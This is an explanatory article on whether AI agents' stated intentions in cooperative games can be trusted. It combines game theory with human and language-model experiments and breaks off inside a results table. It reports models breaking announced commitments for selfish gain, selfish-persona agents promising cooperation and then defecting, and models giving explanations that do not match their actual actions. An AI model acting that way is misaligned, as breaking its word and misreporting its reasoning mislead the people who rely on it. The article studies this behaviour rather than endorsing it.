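# Can People Trust What an AI Says It Will Do in Cooperative Games?

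## What does it mean to trust what an AI says it will do?

A cooperative game, in the everyday sense, is one in which all the players do better if everyone cooperates, but a player who cooperates alone may lose out. Economists and psychologists have long used such games, usually with small cash payments, to study how promises work between people. Now that AI systems can hold a conversation, researchers also run the games with an AI as a player, and a person must decide how much to rely on its messages.

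Suppose an AI writes "I will cooperate", and a person must choose a move without seeing the AI's. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) set up this exchange in university laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham, where 180 of their 234 participants played against OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. In one condition, the person and the AI could chat for 120 seconds before simultaneously picking A (cooperate) or B (defect), and the rules did not require either to do what they had written. Participants earned eight pence a point.

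The AI in such an experiment is a language model agent. Experimenters take a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to generate text) and use written instructions to give it a role in the game, a way to send messages and a way to choose actions. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for agents built on GPT-4. The opening instructions gave the model a cooperative, selfish or fair persona and the rules of the game, reworded to make it less likely to fall back on memorised textbook answers. In the message stage, further prompts led the model to compare the possible outcomes and write something that might influence the person's choice. In the action stage, the model weighed the payoffs, reviewed the conversation and earlier results, and picked A or B. The model therefore produces its promise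 and its move separately, and although its input includes the promise when it picks the move, nothing forces the two to match.

### Four games

What the person should do about the message depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos used these points, with the person's listed first:

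| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Person defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

Let *p* be the chance that the AI cooperates. Cooperating earns the person 30*p* points on average and defecting earns 17 + 20*p*, so defecting always earns at least 7 points more. If the game happens once and the person cares only about points, even a promise they fully believe can't make cooperating the better choice. A repeated game is different because the same partners meet over several rounds and can respond to each other's earlier actions, so someone who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later. In the experiment, every round had an 80% chance of leading to another, which makes five rounds on average.

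The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating is best if the other cooperates, and defecting is safer if the other may not. With illustrative numbers:

| | AI hunts stag | AI hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Person hunts stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **Person hunts hare** | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

If the person thinks the AI will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns them 10*p* on average, while hunting hare earns a sure 7. They should therefore hunt stag only if *p* is above 70%. A message from the AI is useful here if it raises the person's estimate above that threshold.

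In the trust game, the players move in turn. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) let the first player either end the game with 30 points for each player or pass the decision to the second player. The second player could then share, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. A first player who cares only about points should pass if the chance that the second player will share is above three in seven, or about 43%. The promise that matters is therefore the second player's promise to share, which could persuade the first player to pass, but which the second player would then gain 30 points by breaking.

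An AI that wants points has no reason to mislead its partner in a game with fully shared payoffs. Suppose a person and an AI must each choose the left or the right door, and both earn 10 points if they choose the same door and nothing otherwise. The AI gains nothing by announcing "left" and going right. The person may still doubt the AI's competence, since it may have misread the rules or may fail to act on its own announcement.

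### Promises, threats and cheap talk

A stated intention is a message in which a player says what it will do. In a promise, the player announces an action the listener wants, as in "I will cooperate". In a threat, the player says it will lower the listener's payoff if the listener acts in a certain way. Anwar and Georgalos classified the wording "if you play B, I'll switch to B next round", which is a threat against a partner thinking of defecting. Promises and threats often occur together. GPT-5.2 made a promise in 97.5% of its pre-game chats and threatened punishment in 95.5%.

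All of this is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987) defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The sender remains free to make any move, and no court or referee can check the message and enforce it. The message can still be useful. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) rejected two assumptions that economists sometimes make: that talk generally brings about good outcomes, and that nobody should ever believe it. Whether a promise deserves belief depends largely on whether the speaker would still want to keep it once the listener had acted on it.

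A message is credible if it is worth believing, given the speaker's incentives, abilities and record. Credibility is different from being believed, because people may believe an empty promise or dismiss a sound one.

An obvious way to measure an AI's reliability is its follow-through rate, the share of stated intentions that it carries out when the occasion arises. Whether the occasion arises matters most for threats, because an AI that threatens to punish defection but never encounters any has neither kept nor broken its word. It also matters whether the AI wrote the announcement itself. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned public announcements to nine models and then had each model choose its real action in private. This gave every model the same incentives to deviate, which makes the models easier to compare. But a model that departs from an announcement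 it was assigned has not broken a promise in quite the way GPT-5.2 would have if it had gone back on what it said in a chat.

### Prediction, belief and cooperation

"Can the person trust the AI?" combines three questions: whether the AI's message predicts its action, whether the person believes the message, and whether the person cooperates in return. Anwar and Georgalos separate the first two in their theory. They expect talk to sustain cooperation with an AI if its stated intentions are informative about what it does next and the human finds them credible. A study that records only whether people cooperated cannot show which of these conditions held, because a person may cooperate after a message that doesn't predict the AI's action, or defect against an AI that does what it says.

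Prediction comes down to arithmetic. A message is informative if the AI sends it more often before one action than before another. Take a person who starts out thinking it 50% likely that the AI will cooperate, and an AI that writes "I will cooperate" in 95% of the games in which it goes on to cooperate and in 80% of those in which it goes on to defect. In 200 such games it cooperates in 100, having promised in 95 of them, and defects in 100, having promised in 80. A person who has just read the promise is therefore in one of 175 games, and in 95 of those the AI will cooperate. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts it this way:

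P(cooperates | promise) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The promise has moved the forecast by four percentage points. If an otherwise identical AI sent the same promise before only 10% of its defections, the calculation would become 0.475 / 0.525, and the forecast would rise to about 90%. The forecasts differ only because the second AI makes the promise less often when it is going to defect. In the stag hunt above, where the person needs a forecast over 70% to choose stag, hare is still the better choice after the first AI's promise, but stag is better after the second AI's.

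A missing promise is also informative. The first AI nearly always promises, so if it doesn't, the forecast that it will cooperate drops from 50% to 20%, because it leaves the promise out before 5% of its cooperative moves and 20% of its defections. In the trust game, where 43% is enough, a person who begins at 50% would already pass the decision on, so only a missing promise would change their choice.

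Language models may be closer to the first AI than to the second. GPT-5.2 made a promise in 97.5% of its chats when it could talk only before a game, and in 99.2% when it could talk before every round. Promises that common can hardly help people tell games where it will cooperate from games where it won't. By Bayes' rule, the forecast after a promise cannot exceed the starting forecast divided by the overall rate of promising, so an accurate forecast of 90% could rise to about 92% at most. People were still right to expect GPT-5.2 to open by cooperating, since it did so in at least 89% of games at every stage of the experiment, and in 98 to 100% when there was no chat. Its promises were reliable because it nearly always cooperates, and someone who already knew that would have learned almost nothing from them.

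A newcomer who doesn't know what kind of AI they are playing with can learn from its promise to cooperate only if uncooperative AIs make such promises less often. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents with the selfish persona frequently agreed with people to cooperate, as the cooperative and fair agents did, but the selfish agents then frequently defected.

An AI's announcements can also be informative when it doesn't follow through on them. An AI that always did the reverse of what it announced would have a follow-through rate of zero, but anyone who had noticed the pattern could predict its actions perfectly. A broken announcement also does not necessarily leave the partner worse off. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports high rates of broken commitments among both Llama and GPT models in the same game, but the Llama agents ended up cooperating while the GPT agents defected.

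### Believing a promise and exploiting it

Belief is harder to observe than action, and the simplest way to measure it is to ask people to predict what their partner will do. Karpus and colleagues had each participant predict the partner's choice and rate their confidence from 50% ("a random guess") to 100%. Wang and colleagues asked afterwards how trustworthy the partner had seemed, which is a less precise measure because a person can find a partner trustworthy in general and still doubt a particular promise. Anwar and Georgalos recorded chats and choices but no predictions, and they suggest measuring beliefs as a natural next step.

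The distinction matters because believing a promise can give a person a reason to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a person who is certain that the AI will cooperate expects 30 points from cooperating and 37 from defecting. The more firmly the person believes the promise, the less risky defecting seems.

Some people exploit a partner they expect to cooperate, and in the United States they do so more readily when the partner is a machine. Karpus and colleagues compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from an earlier American experiment. Each participant played one game, without messages. The machine partner cooperated at random, as often as people in the same position had, and was not a language model. In the trust game, American second movers knew that their partner had already cooperated, yet 34% shared the points with a machine, against 75% with a human. In the prisoner's dilemma,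 among Americans who predicted that their partner would cooperate, 54% cooperated with the machine and 71% with the human. In Japan the corresponding figures were 70% and 73%, too close to establish a difference. The American gap is an instance of the machine penalty, researchers' term for people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine. Low expectations cannot explain it here, because these players either predicted cooperation or knew it had already happened. However, the published percentages imply that about one in six of the Americans who expected the machine to defect cooperated with it anyway.

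The same gap can appear when the machine makes promises. The cooperative agents in the experiment by Wang and colleagues consistently kept their word, and participants rated them more trustworthy than human partners. Yet people cooperated with them less than with humans, and more often broke their own promises to them. Those participants, mostly students at Chinese universities, met a new partner in every round, so a partner they had exploited could not retaliate. Nobody asked them to predict their partner's choice in each round, so some may have defected because they doubted the agent would keep its promise. But that explanation fits poorly with their rating these agents as more trustworthy than humans.

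What it means to trust an AI's promise may depend partly on what the AI's payoffs represent. Points in a game can be worth money to a student but have no obvious value to a language model. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that experiments differ drastically in what happens to a machine's earnings and in what participants are told about this. In their online experiment with 1,198 people, participants reciprocated substantially more when they knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew that nobody would. Two people who equally believe an AI's promise may therefore treat the AI quite differently, depending on who, if anyone, they think receives its earnings.

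## When does game theory say a costless promise should be believed?

Game theorists judge a promise by what the speaker stands to gain from it. A self-interested speaker making a costless promise will say whatever leads the listener to act in the speaker's favour. A listener who knows this has reason to believe a message only if such a speaker would rather send it when it is true than when it is false. How much the speaker can credibly tell the listener therefore depends on how far their interests agree.

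*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) formalized this idea. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Farrell and Rabin illustrate the model with a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who must decide how demanding and well paid her job will be. The employer wants the job to match her ability, while Sally wants one slightly above it.

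Suppose ability runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and Sally wants a job 0.05 above her true level. If the employer took her claims at face value, she would add 0.05. If the employer subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, she would add 0.10. The employer therefore can't rely on exact reports, because she would exaggerate more to offset any correction. Vaguer reports can be credible. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone, Sally says only "low" (below 0.13), "middle" (0.13 to 0.47) or "high" (above 0.47), and the employer picks a job at the midpoint of that range. If her ability is 0.10, she would like a job at 0.15. Saying "low" gets her a job at 0.07, and saying "middle" gets her one at 0.30. She tells the truth because even the smallest exaggeration would put her further from the job she wants.

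When the gap between what the two sides want is 0.05, Sally's message can distinguish at most three ranges. A gap of 0.01 allows up to seven, and a gap of 0.25 or more leaves only one, so her message carries no information. More generally, Crawford and Sobel showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

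That proviso matters because an equilibrium without communication always exists too. If the employer ignores everything Sally says, she might as well talk at random, which makes the employer right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but find the outcome absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

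### Two tests for a promise

Sally's ability is already fixed when she speaks, but a promise concerns an action the speaker has yet to take, so the listener's belief can change what the speaker wants to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

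In the two-door game, where a person and an AI earn points only by choosing the same door, the announcement "left" passes both tests. Once the AI expects the person to go left, it wants to go left too, and an AI that planned to go right would not want the person to expect it to go left. Farrell and Rabin consider such messages highly credible.

The promise "I will cooperate" fails both tests in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, if the person believes the promise and cooperates, the AI earns 30 points by keeping it and 37 by breaking it, so the promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling either, because an AI that plans to defect also gains if the person believes the promise: the person's cooperation raises the AI's earnings from 17 points to 37.

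### Aumann's objection

The stag hunt is harder to settle. In the version above, a hare was worth 7 points whatever the other hunter did, so a hare hunter had nothing to gain from a false promise. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann examined a version in which two hare hunters compete for the same animals, while a lone hare hunter has them all:

| | AI hunts stag | AI hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
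| **Person hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Person hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

"I will hunt stag" is self-committing here, since an AI that has convinced the person earns 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it. But the promise isn't self-signalling. An AI that intends to hunt hare earns 8 if the person hunts stag and 7 if the person doesn't, so it gains a point if the same promise persuades the person to hunt stag. Aumann concluded that even an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". If players are equally likely to make the promise whichever action they intend, then by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the listener's forecast. If the person thinks the AI will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns the person 9*p* on average and hunting hare earns 7 + *p*, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 87.5%.

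Farrell and Rabin found this argument forceful but suspected that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. Farrell had pointed out in 1988 that the order of decisions might matter. Aumann's argument is compelling for a player who has already chosen hare and is now deciding what to say. But a player who speaks before choosing does better by keeping the promise if it has persuaded the other player to hunt stag. This reasoning is circular, because the speaker should keep the promise if the listener is likely to believe it, and the listener should believe it if the speaker is likely to keep it.

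*Language, Meaning, and Games* (Demichelis and Weibull, 2008) solves the problem by giving players a very weak preference for honesty. They care about payoffs first, but between two equally profitable options they prefer the one that fits the literal meaning of their message. When both players can talk, only the efficient outcome (both hunting stag) is then evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that a population that behaves this way will not drift into behaving otherwise. In a comment on the paper, Heller showed that the result depends on a sharp break in these preferences, with honesty mattering only when payoffs are exactly equal, and not on small costs of lying as such.

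### What players did

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's claim with students in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, the experimenter paired players anonymously. One player in each pair marked a slip of paper to show which option they intended to play, and then both chose. In a version that used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, senders promised to hunt stag in 89 of 90 pairings and kept 79 of those promises, or 89%. That rate was just above the 87.5% at which believing a promise became profitable, but receivers hunted stag after 85 of the 89 promises. Across this and two less risky versions, both players hunted stag in 86% of pairings, compared with 16% when nobody could send a message.

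Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to see whether players felt bound by what they had written, and they did not. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds. In those 71 rounds, senders cooperated 7 times and receivers 6 times. The students were willing to write something false when it suited them, and their partners knew it. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, only the stag hunt promise is self-committing, and neither game's promise is self-signalling.

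The results also supported Farrell's point about timing. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, they announced stag in 147 of 180 rounds but had chosen it in only 84 of those. The messages still carried some information, because senders announced stag in 84 of the 85 rounds in which they had chosen it, compared with 63 of the 95 in which they had chosen hare. A stag message therefore raised the probability that the sender had chosen stag from 47% to 57%. With the payoffs in that treatment, the probability had to be above 80% for hunting stag to be the receiver's better choice. Results varied widely between groups, however. After a stag message, players in one group of six hunted stag in only 3 of 46 choices, while those in another did so in all 60.

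*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reported results from Manchester that were much closer to Aumann's prediction. It compared two stag hunts in which each player earned 1,000 points if both took the risky option. In one, the safe option paid 800 whatever the partner did, so a player who meant to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone. In the other, the safe option paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not, which gave a player who meant to play safe the motive to mislead that Aumann described. Both players announced their intentions at the same time by computer. They announced the risky option at similar rates in the two games (86% and 81%). When both announced it, both followed through on 137 of 148 occasions (93%) in the game without the motive to mislead, but on only 32 of 130 (25%) in the game with it.

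Charness later tried the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona with one-way written messages. All 120 messages promised the risky option, and senders kept 89% of them, so the payoffs alone can't explain the broken agreements in Manchester. Two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, players may take a handwritten mark more seriously than a key press, and the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other. Charness drew no firm conclusion. Evidently, a promise that is self-committing but not self-signalling can work very well or rather badly, depending on what players expect of each other.

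Removing every reason to lie is not always enough either. In a third game, Clark and colleagues arranged the payoffs so that a player who chose the safe option wanted the partner to choose it too, so promises to take the risk should have been fully credible. Yet players announced the risky option only about half the time, and play settled on the safe one, which paid 900 points compared with 1,000 for the risky one. Players may not bother to promise the risky option when the safe one is nearly as good.

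### When there may be another round

Repetition can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Take the payoffs of Anwar and Georgalos again, and suppose both players follow a strategy known as grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. Let *d* be the chance of another round. A player who keeps cooperating gets 30 points a round, for an expected total of

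30 + 30*d* + 30*d*² + … = 30 / (1 − *d*)

A player who defects now gets 37 once and then 17 in every later round:

37 + 17*d* / (1 − *d*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 30 ≥ 37(1 − *d*) + 17*d*, which simplifies to 20*d* ≥ 7, or *d* ≥ 0.35. With an 80% chance of another round, cooperating earns 150 points on average and defecting earns 105. Defecting gains 7 points once, then loses 13 points in each later round, and there are four later rounds on average.

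So two selfish players can sustain cooperation once the chance of another round reaches 35%, but they won't necessarily do so. Anwar and Georgalos note that mutual defection is also an equilibrium of any repeated prisoner's dilemma, since nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who always defects. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do, and a message can influence that expectation.

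How far must it shift? Consider a person who thinks the AI is one of two types. With probability *p* it follows grim trigger, and otherwise it always defects. The person can either follow grim trigger too or defect throughout. At an 80% chance of another round, the person's expected totals are:

| | AI cooperates until betrayed | AI always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates until betrayed** | 150 | 68 |
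| **Person always defects** | 105 | 85 |

The total is 68 because the person gets nothing in the opening round, sees the AI defect, and then earns 17 per round for an average of four more rounds. Cooperating at first therefore yields 150*p* + 68(1 − *p*) = 82*p* + 68. Defecting throughout yields 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*) = 20*p* + 85. The two are equal when 62*p* = 17, so cooperating at first yields more if *p* is above about 27.4%.

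The table is a stag hunt, but the person needs far less confidence in their partner than Aumann's 87.5%. A person who trusts the wrong partner loses 17 points, because the AI's first move reveals which kind of partner it is, while one who trusts the right partner gains 45. The confidence needed depends heavily on how long the game is expected to last. It is about 13% if the chance of another round is 90%, and 74% if that chance is 50%.

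A promise only has to raise the person's forecast that the AI will cooperate above 27.4%. Suppose the forecast starts at 20%, which is too low for the person to cooperate. Two AIs were compared earlier. A promise from the one that promises nearly as often before defecting as before cooperating raises the forecast to just 23%, so the person should still defect. A promise from the one that rarely promises before defecting raises it to 70%, so cooperating makes sense. To raise the forecast from 20% to above 27.4%, the promise has to be about one and a half times as common from a cooperative AI as from an uncooperative one. A person who already thought cooperation 50% likely would need no message.

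Aumann's objection applies here as well. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut output to keep prices high. The proposal is self-committing if each firm will punish the other for cheating, but it isn't self-signalling, since a firm that means to cheat also wants its rival to cut output. With the payoffs above, an AI that always defects expects 105 points if the person trusts it and 85 if not, so a false promise gains it 20 points if believed. A cooperative AI gains much more from trust (150 points against 68), but both types will make the promise because neither loses anything by making it. Farrell and Rabin add that such an offer would become self-signalling if the punishment left a cheat sufficiently worse off than if nobody had tried to cooperate. Here, a defector that is caught only goes back to the 17 points a round that it would have earned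 anyway.

The 27.4% threshold also depends on the partner being unforgiving. Suppose the cooperative type plays tit-for-tat, copying the person's last move. The person could defect in the opening round and see what the AI does. If the AI cooperated, the person could accept one round of retaliation and cooperate from then on, for an expected total of 37 + 0 + 0.64 × 150 = 133 points. If it defected, the person has lost nothing. This cautious approach yields an expected 48*p* + 85 points, which beats immediate cooperation when *p* is below 50%. The person loses less by withholding trust at the start if the partner forgives, so the partner's promise has to be more convincing.

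### Why people keep promises that cost them money

The calculations so far assume that players care only about their own payoffs, but people often keep promises that such players would break. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied this in *Promises and Partnership*, using a trust game in California. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or enter a partnership with player B. If A entered, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10 and A $12, unless the die came up one, in which case A got nothing. In some sessions, B could first send A a handwritten message. A selfish B would never roll, so the message should have made no difference, but promises to roll led to much more cooperation.

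Their explanation is guilt aversion, a dislike of letting other people down. Let *t* be how likely B thinks A considers it that B will roll. A then expects about $10 × *t* from entering, because a roll is worth $10 to A on average, and that is the amount by which B disappoints A by taking the $14. If *g* measures how strongly B feels guilt, B will roll when

14 − 10*gt* < 10, or *gt* > 0.4

If player B has *g* = 0.5, B will roll only if *t* is above 80%. If B thinks that A puts the chance of a roll at 60%, B takes the money. If a promise raises that figure to 90%, B rolls. B's promise works by creating an expectation that B would feel bad about betraying. One rival explanation is that players wanted to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that a double-blind repeat of the experiment, designed to rule this out, produced results statistically indistinguishable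 from the original.

A correlation between expectations and promise-keeping does not prove that guilt is the cause, though, because people who intend to keep their word may assume that others can tell. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the effect of a partner's expectations from the effect of having made the promise, in an experiment with 192 students in Jena. Pairs exchanged messages, and most promised to roll if they were randomly chosen to decide. The computer then gave half of the deciders a new partner. Deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner, but the partners did not know whether they had been switched. A partner who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect a roll whether or not they had been switched.

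Deciders who had made a promise and still faced the same partner rolled 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but now faced someone holding another person's promise rolled 54% of the time, although they thought their partners expected about as much. The rate was similar (52%) when the new partner had received no promise from anyone. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own promises, apart from any wish to meet expectations. The preference is far from universal, since deciders broke more than a quarter of their promises to an unchanged partner, and over half would have rolled without owing the partner anything.

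Either motive can make a promise self-committing when money alone does not. Suppose a speaker in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma finds breaking a promise as unpleasant as losing 10 points. If the listener cooperates, keeping the promise is worth 30 points to the speaker, and breaking it is worth only 27 after subtracting those 10. Farrell and Rabin mention evidence that people playing for moderate stakes treat the prisoner's dilemma much like a stag hunt, wanting to cooperate if the other does. These motives have limits, as the broken promises in Barcelona show. A sender there who kept the promise risked getting 10 pesetas while the partner took 120. Vanberg's deciders did not face that risk, because their partners had no move and so could not exploit them.

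### Which of these reasons apply to an AI?

The tests for credibility start from what the speaker wants. In an experiment with cash prizes, we can reasonably assume that people prefer more money to less. A language model's goals, however, depend on its training and instructions. If it is instructed to maximise its own points and does so competently, the analysis for a selfish player applies. If it is instructed to be fair, it may not value the extra 7 points from defecting, and its promise could be self-committing even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents built on the same model kept or broke their agreements depending on the persona in their instructions. A person who sees only the payoff table and the chat cannot tell which kind of agent made the promise.

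Game theory's analysis of promises also assumes that the players are competent. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, argue that neither cheap-talk theory nor experiments with people settle what to expect from language models' messages. They had four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) play repeated games against copies of themselves. Without messages, one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, switched between its two options every round in 91.5% of its runs. It often did so even in a game where cooperating was the better choice whatever the partner did. A player like that neither always defects nor cooperates until betrayed, so the 27.4% threshold is not useful for predicting its behaviour. Across the four models, exchanging a sentence before each round cut the rate of switching from 64% to 19%, although the messages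 did not change the incentives. Larger models may play quite differently, but the result shows that a message can alter a model's behaviour in ways that an analysis of incentives would miss.

A shared language is easier to assume, because language models learn from human text what "I will cooperate" ordinarily means. The effect of future rounds is less certain. An AI can respond to earlier moves only if its input includes them, and the prospect of punishment will deter it only if it gives weight to points in later rounds.

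Guilt aversion requires a speaker to estimate what the partner expects and to dislike disappointing the partner. A language model may well be able to make the estimate, but that doesn't mean it dislikes disappointing anyone. Training could still give it a steady tendency to do what it said it would, which would serve the person as well as the preference for keeping promises that Vanberg found, whether or not the model feels anything. People have to watch what the model does to establish that it has this tendency, which may not hold under different instructions.

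## How often do language models do what they announced?

In 2026, overlapping teams of researchers published two studies that compared thousands of announcements by language models with the actions that followed. Models broke anywhere from none to nearly all of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Both studies used the same six games:

| Game | What each player chooses | What the player gets |
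|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap dish (worth $5 to the diner, priced at $2) or an expensive one (worth $10, priced at $8) | The dish's worth, minus an equal share of the whole bill |
| Public Goods | How many of 5 tokens to put into a common pool | The tokens kept, plus an equal share of the pool after it grows by half |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to volunteer | $0 for volunteering; otherwise $1 if someone else volunteers and a loss of $5 if nobody does |
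| El Farol Bar | Whether to go to a bar | $10 for going if fewer than half the players go, otherwise a loss of $5; $0 for staying home |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to catch, from 0 to 5 | The catch, or nothing for anyone if the total exceeds three fish per player |
| Weakest Link | An effort from 0 to 5 | $3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 times the player's own effort |

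The Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods are prisoner's dilemmas for groups. With five diners, switching to the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds $1.20 to their share of the bill, so they always end up $3.80 better off. But each diner earns $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Weakest Link is closer to a stag hunt. If everyone else chooses an effort of 5, a player earns $5 by matching them and less by choosing any lower effort, so a promise of high effort is self-committing.

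### Announcements that the models did not write

Shi and colleagues tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played alone. Its prompt contained the rules, an instruction to maximise its payout, what it had "publicly announced", and what the other two to four players had announced. The model then gave its actual action and a brief reason. The researchers tested each model five times on every strategically distinct combination of announcements and used its most common answer for each.

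On average, the models' actions differed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B the lowest, at 29.4%. Group size had almost no effect on the rate.

A model that ignored its own announcement and looked only at the rules and the other players would still sometimes do what it had announced. The researchers assigned the announcements, pairing each one the model could make with each situation the other players could create. Such a model would therefore match its announcement by coincidence half the time in the three games with two options and one time in six in the three games with six. It would depart from 50% of announcements in the first three games and 83% in the others, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini had exactly these rates in all six games, and GPT-5 had them in four. The average for the nine models is lower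 than 66.7%, so on balance the announcements made the models slightly more likely to do what they had announced.

The figure of 56.6% is therefore weak evidence that models are willing to break promises. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that deviates even from an assigned commitment would probably deviate from one it wrote itself. But a model that writes its own announcement can choose one it intends to keep, and it would have been foolish to keep some of the assigned ones. In one scenario, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The other two have announced four each, and the model's assigned announcement is two. If everyone keeps their word, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the model catches one fish instead, it earns $1 and the others keep their catch.

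In the experiment, telling some models they had made a public commitment had no visible effect on what they did. That could matter when an AI takes over a commitment that a person or another system made on its behalf.

### Who gains from the change

Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations by who gained. They assumed that the other players would act as announced, then checked whether each deviation earned the model more than keeping its word would have, and whether the group did better or worse. A deviation is "win-win" if the model gains and the group does no worse, and "selfish" if the model gains and the group does worse. It is "altruistic" if the group gains and the model does not, and "sabotaging" if neither gains. In the lake example, catching one fish is win-win, and catching none is altruistic because it saves the lake for the others. A deviation can count as "win-win" even if only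 the model benefits. For example, a volunteer who backs out because someone else has already volunteered gains $1, but nobody else gains anything.

The models made a win-win deviation 72.9% of the time when one was available, compared with 38.4% for selfish deviations, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones. The researchers take the gap between the first two figures as a sign that most models are more willing to break their word when it does no harm. However, in Weakest Link a player can often gain more from a harmless deviation than from a harmful one, so even a completely selfish player would often avoid the harmful one.

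The Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods are a better test because every profitable deviation in them hurts the group. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took every selfish opportunity, ordering the expensive dish in the first game and contributing nothing in the second, whatever they had announced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about three-quarters of the opportunities in the Diner's Dilemma and just over half in Public Goods.

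A model can also keep an announcement because it fails to see a better option. Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in Public Goods and about 95% in Weakest Link, but in Weakest Link it usually passed up a chance to earn more without hurting the group. In El Farol, it departed from at least 75% of its announcements, so it was not following a general rule of keeping its word. Its five answers to the same question all agreed in only 22% of scenarios, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The published rates count only the most common answer, but a person who plays against the model once may get a different one.

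### Whether the reasoning mentions the announcement

A broken announcement looks more like deception if the model's reasoning acknowledges the change. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasons given in 20,428 cases where a model didn't do what it had announced. In half of them, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4% it mentioned it without acknowledging the change. In 30%, it acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". In the remaining 16%, it used words like "lie" or "betray", or treated the announcement as a strategic move.

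The models differed greatly in how often they mentioned the announcement they were deviating from. It went unmentioned in 83% of GPT-5-mini's deviations but only 19% of those by Qwen3-235B, a larger relative of Qwen3-30B. Shi and colleagues conclude that in most cases where a model broke a promise, it expressed no awareness of doing so. Whether that is right depends on whether neutral acknowledgements count as awareness. If they do, only four of the nine models left most of their deviations unacknowledged.

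These explanations may not be reliable evidence of what the models intended. The researchers assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 an announcement of 0 fish, but after catching five, it wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", giving a motive for a choice it had not made. The rater gave this explanation the top score for strategic awareness. In another published example, Qwen3-30B concluded in its reasoning that it should honour its commitment to catch no fish, but its recorded action was to catch five.

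### When models write their own announcements

*When Agents Lie* avoids the problem of assigned announcements. In each of ten rounds, five agents wrote private plans and then took turns to announce an action, each seeing the announcements before its own. They then chose their real actions in private. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5. These ratings, with a short comment on each player, went into the prompt for the next plan. The researchers ran each game 20 times with groups made up of copies of a single model. The table gives the percentage of announcements that each model broke:

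| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| Public Goods | 26 | 20 | 88 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29 | 62 | 66 |
| El Farol Bar | 49 | 37 | 99 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Weakest Link | 15 | 0 | 25 |

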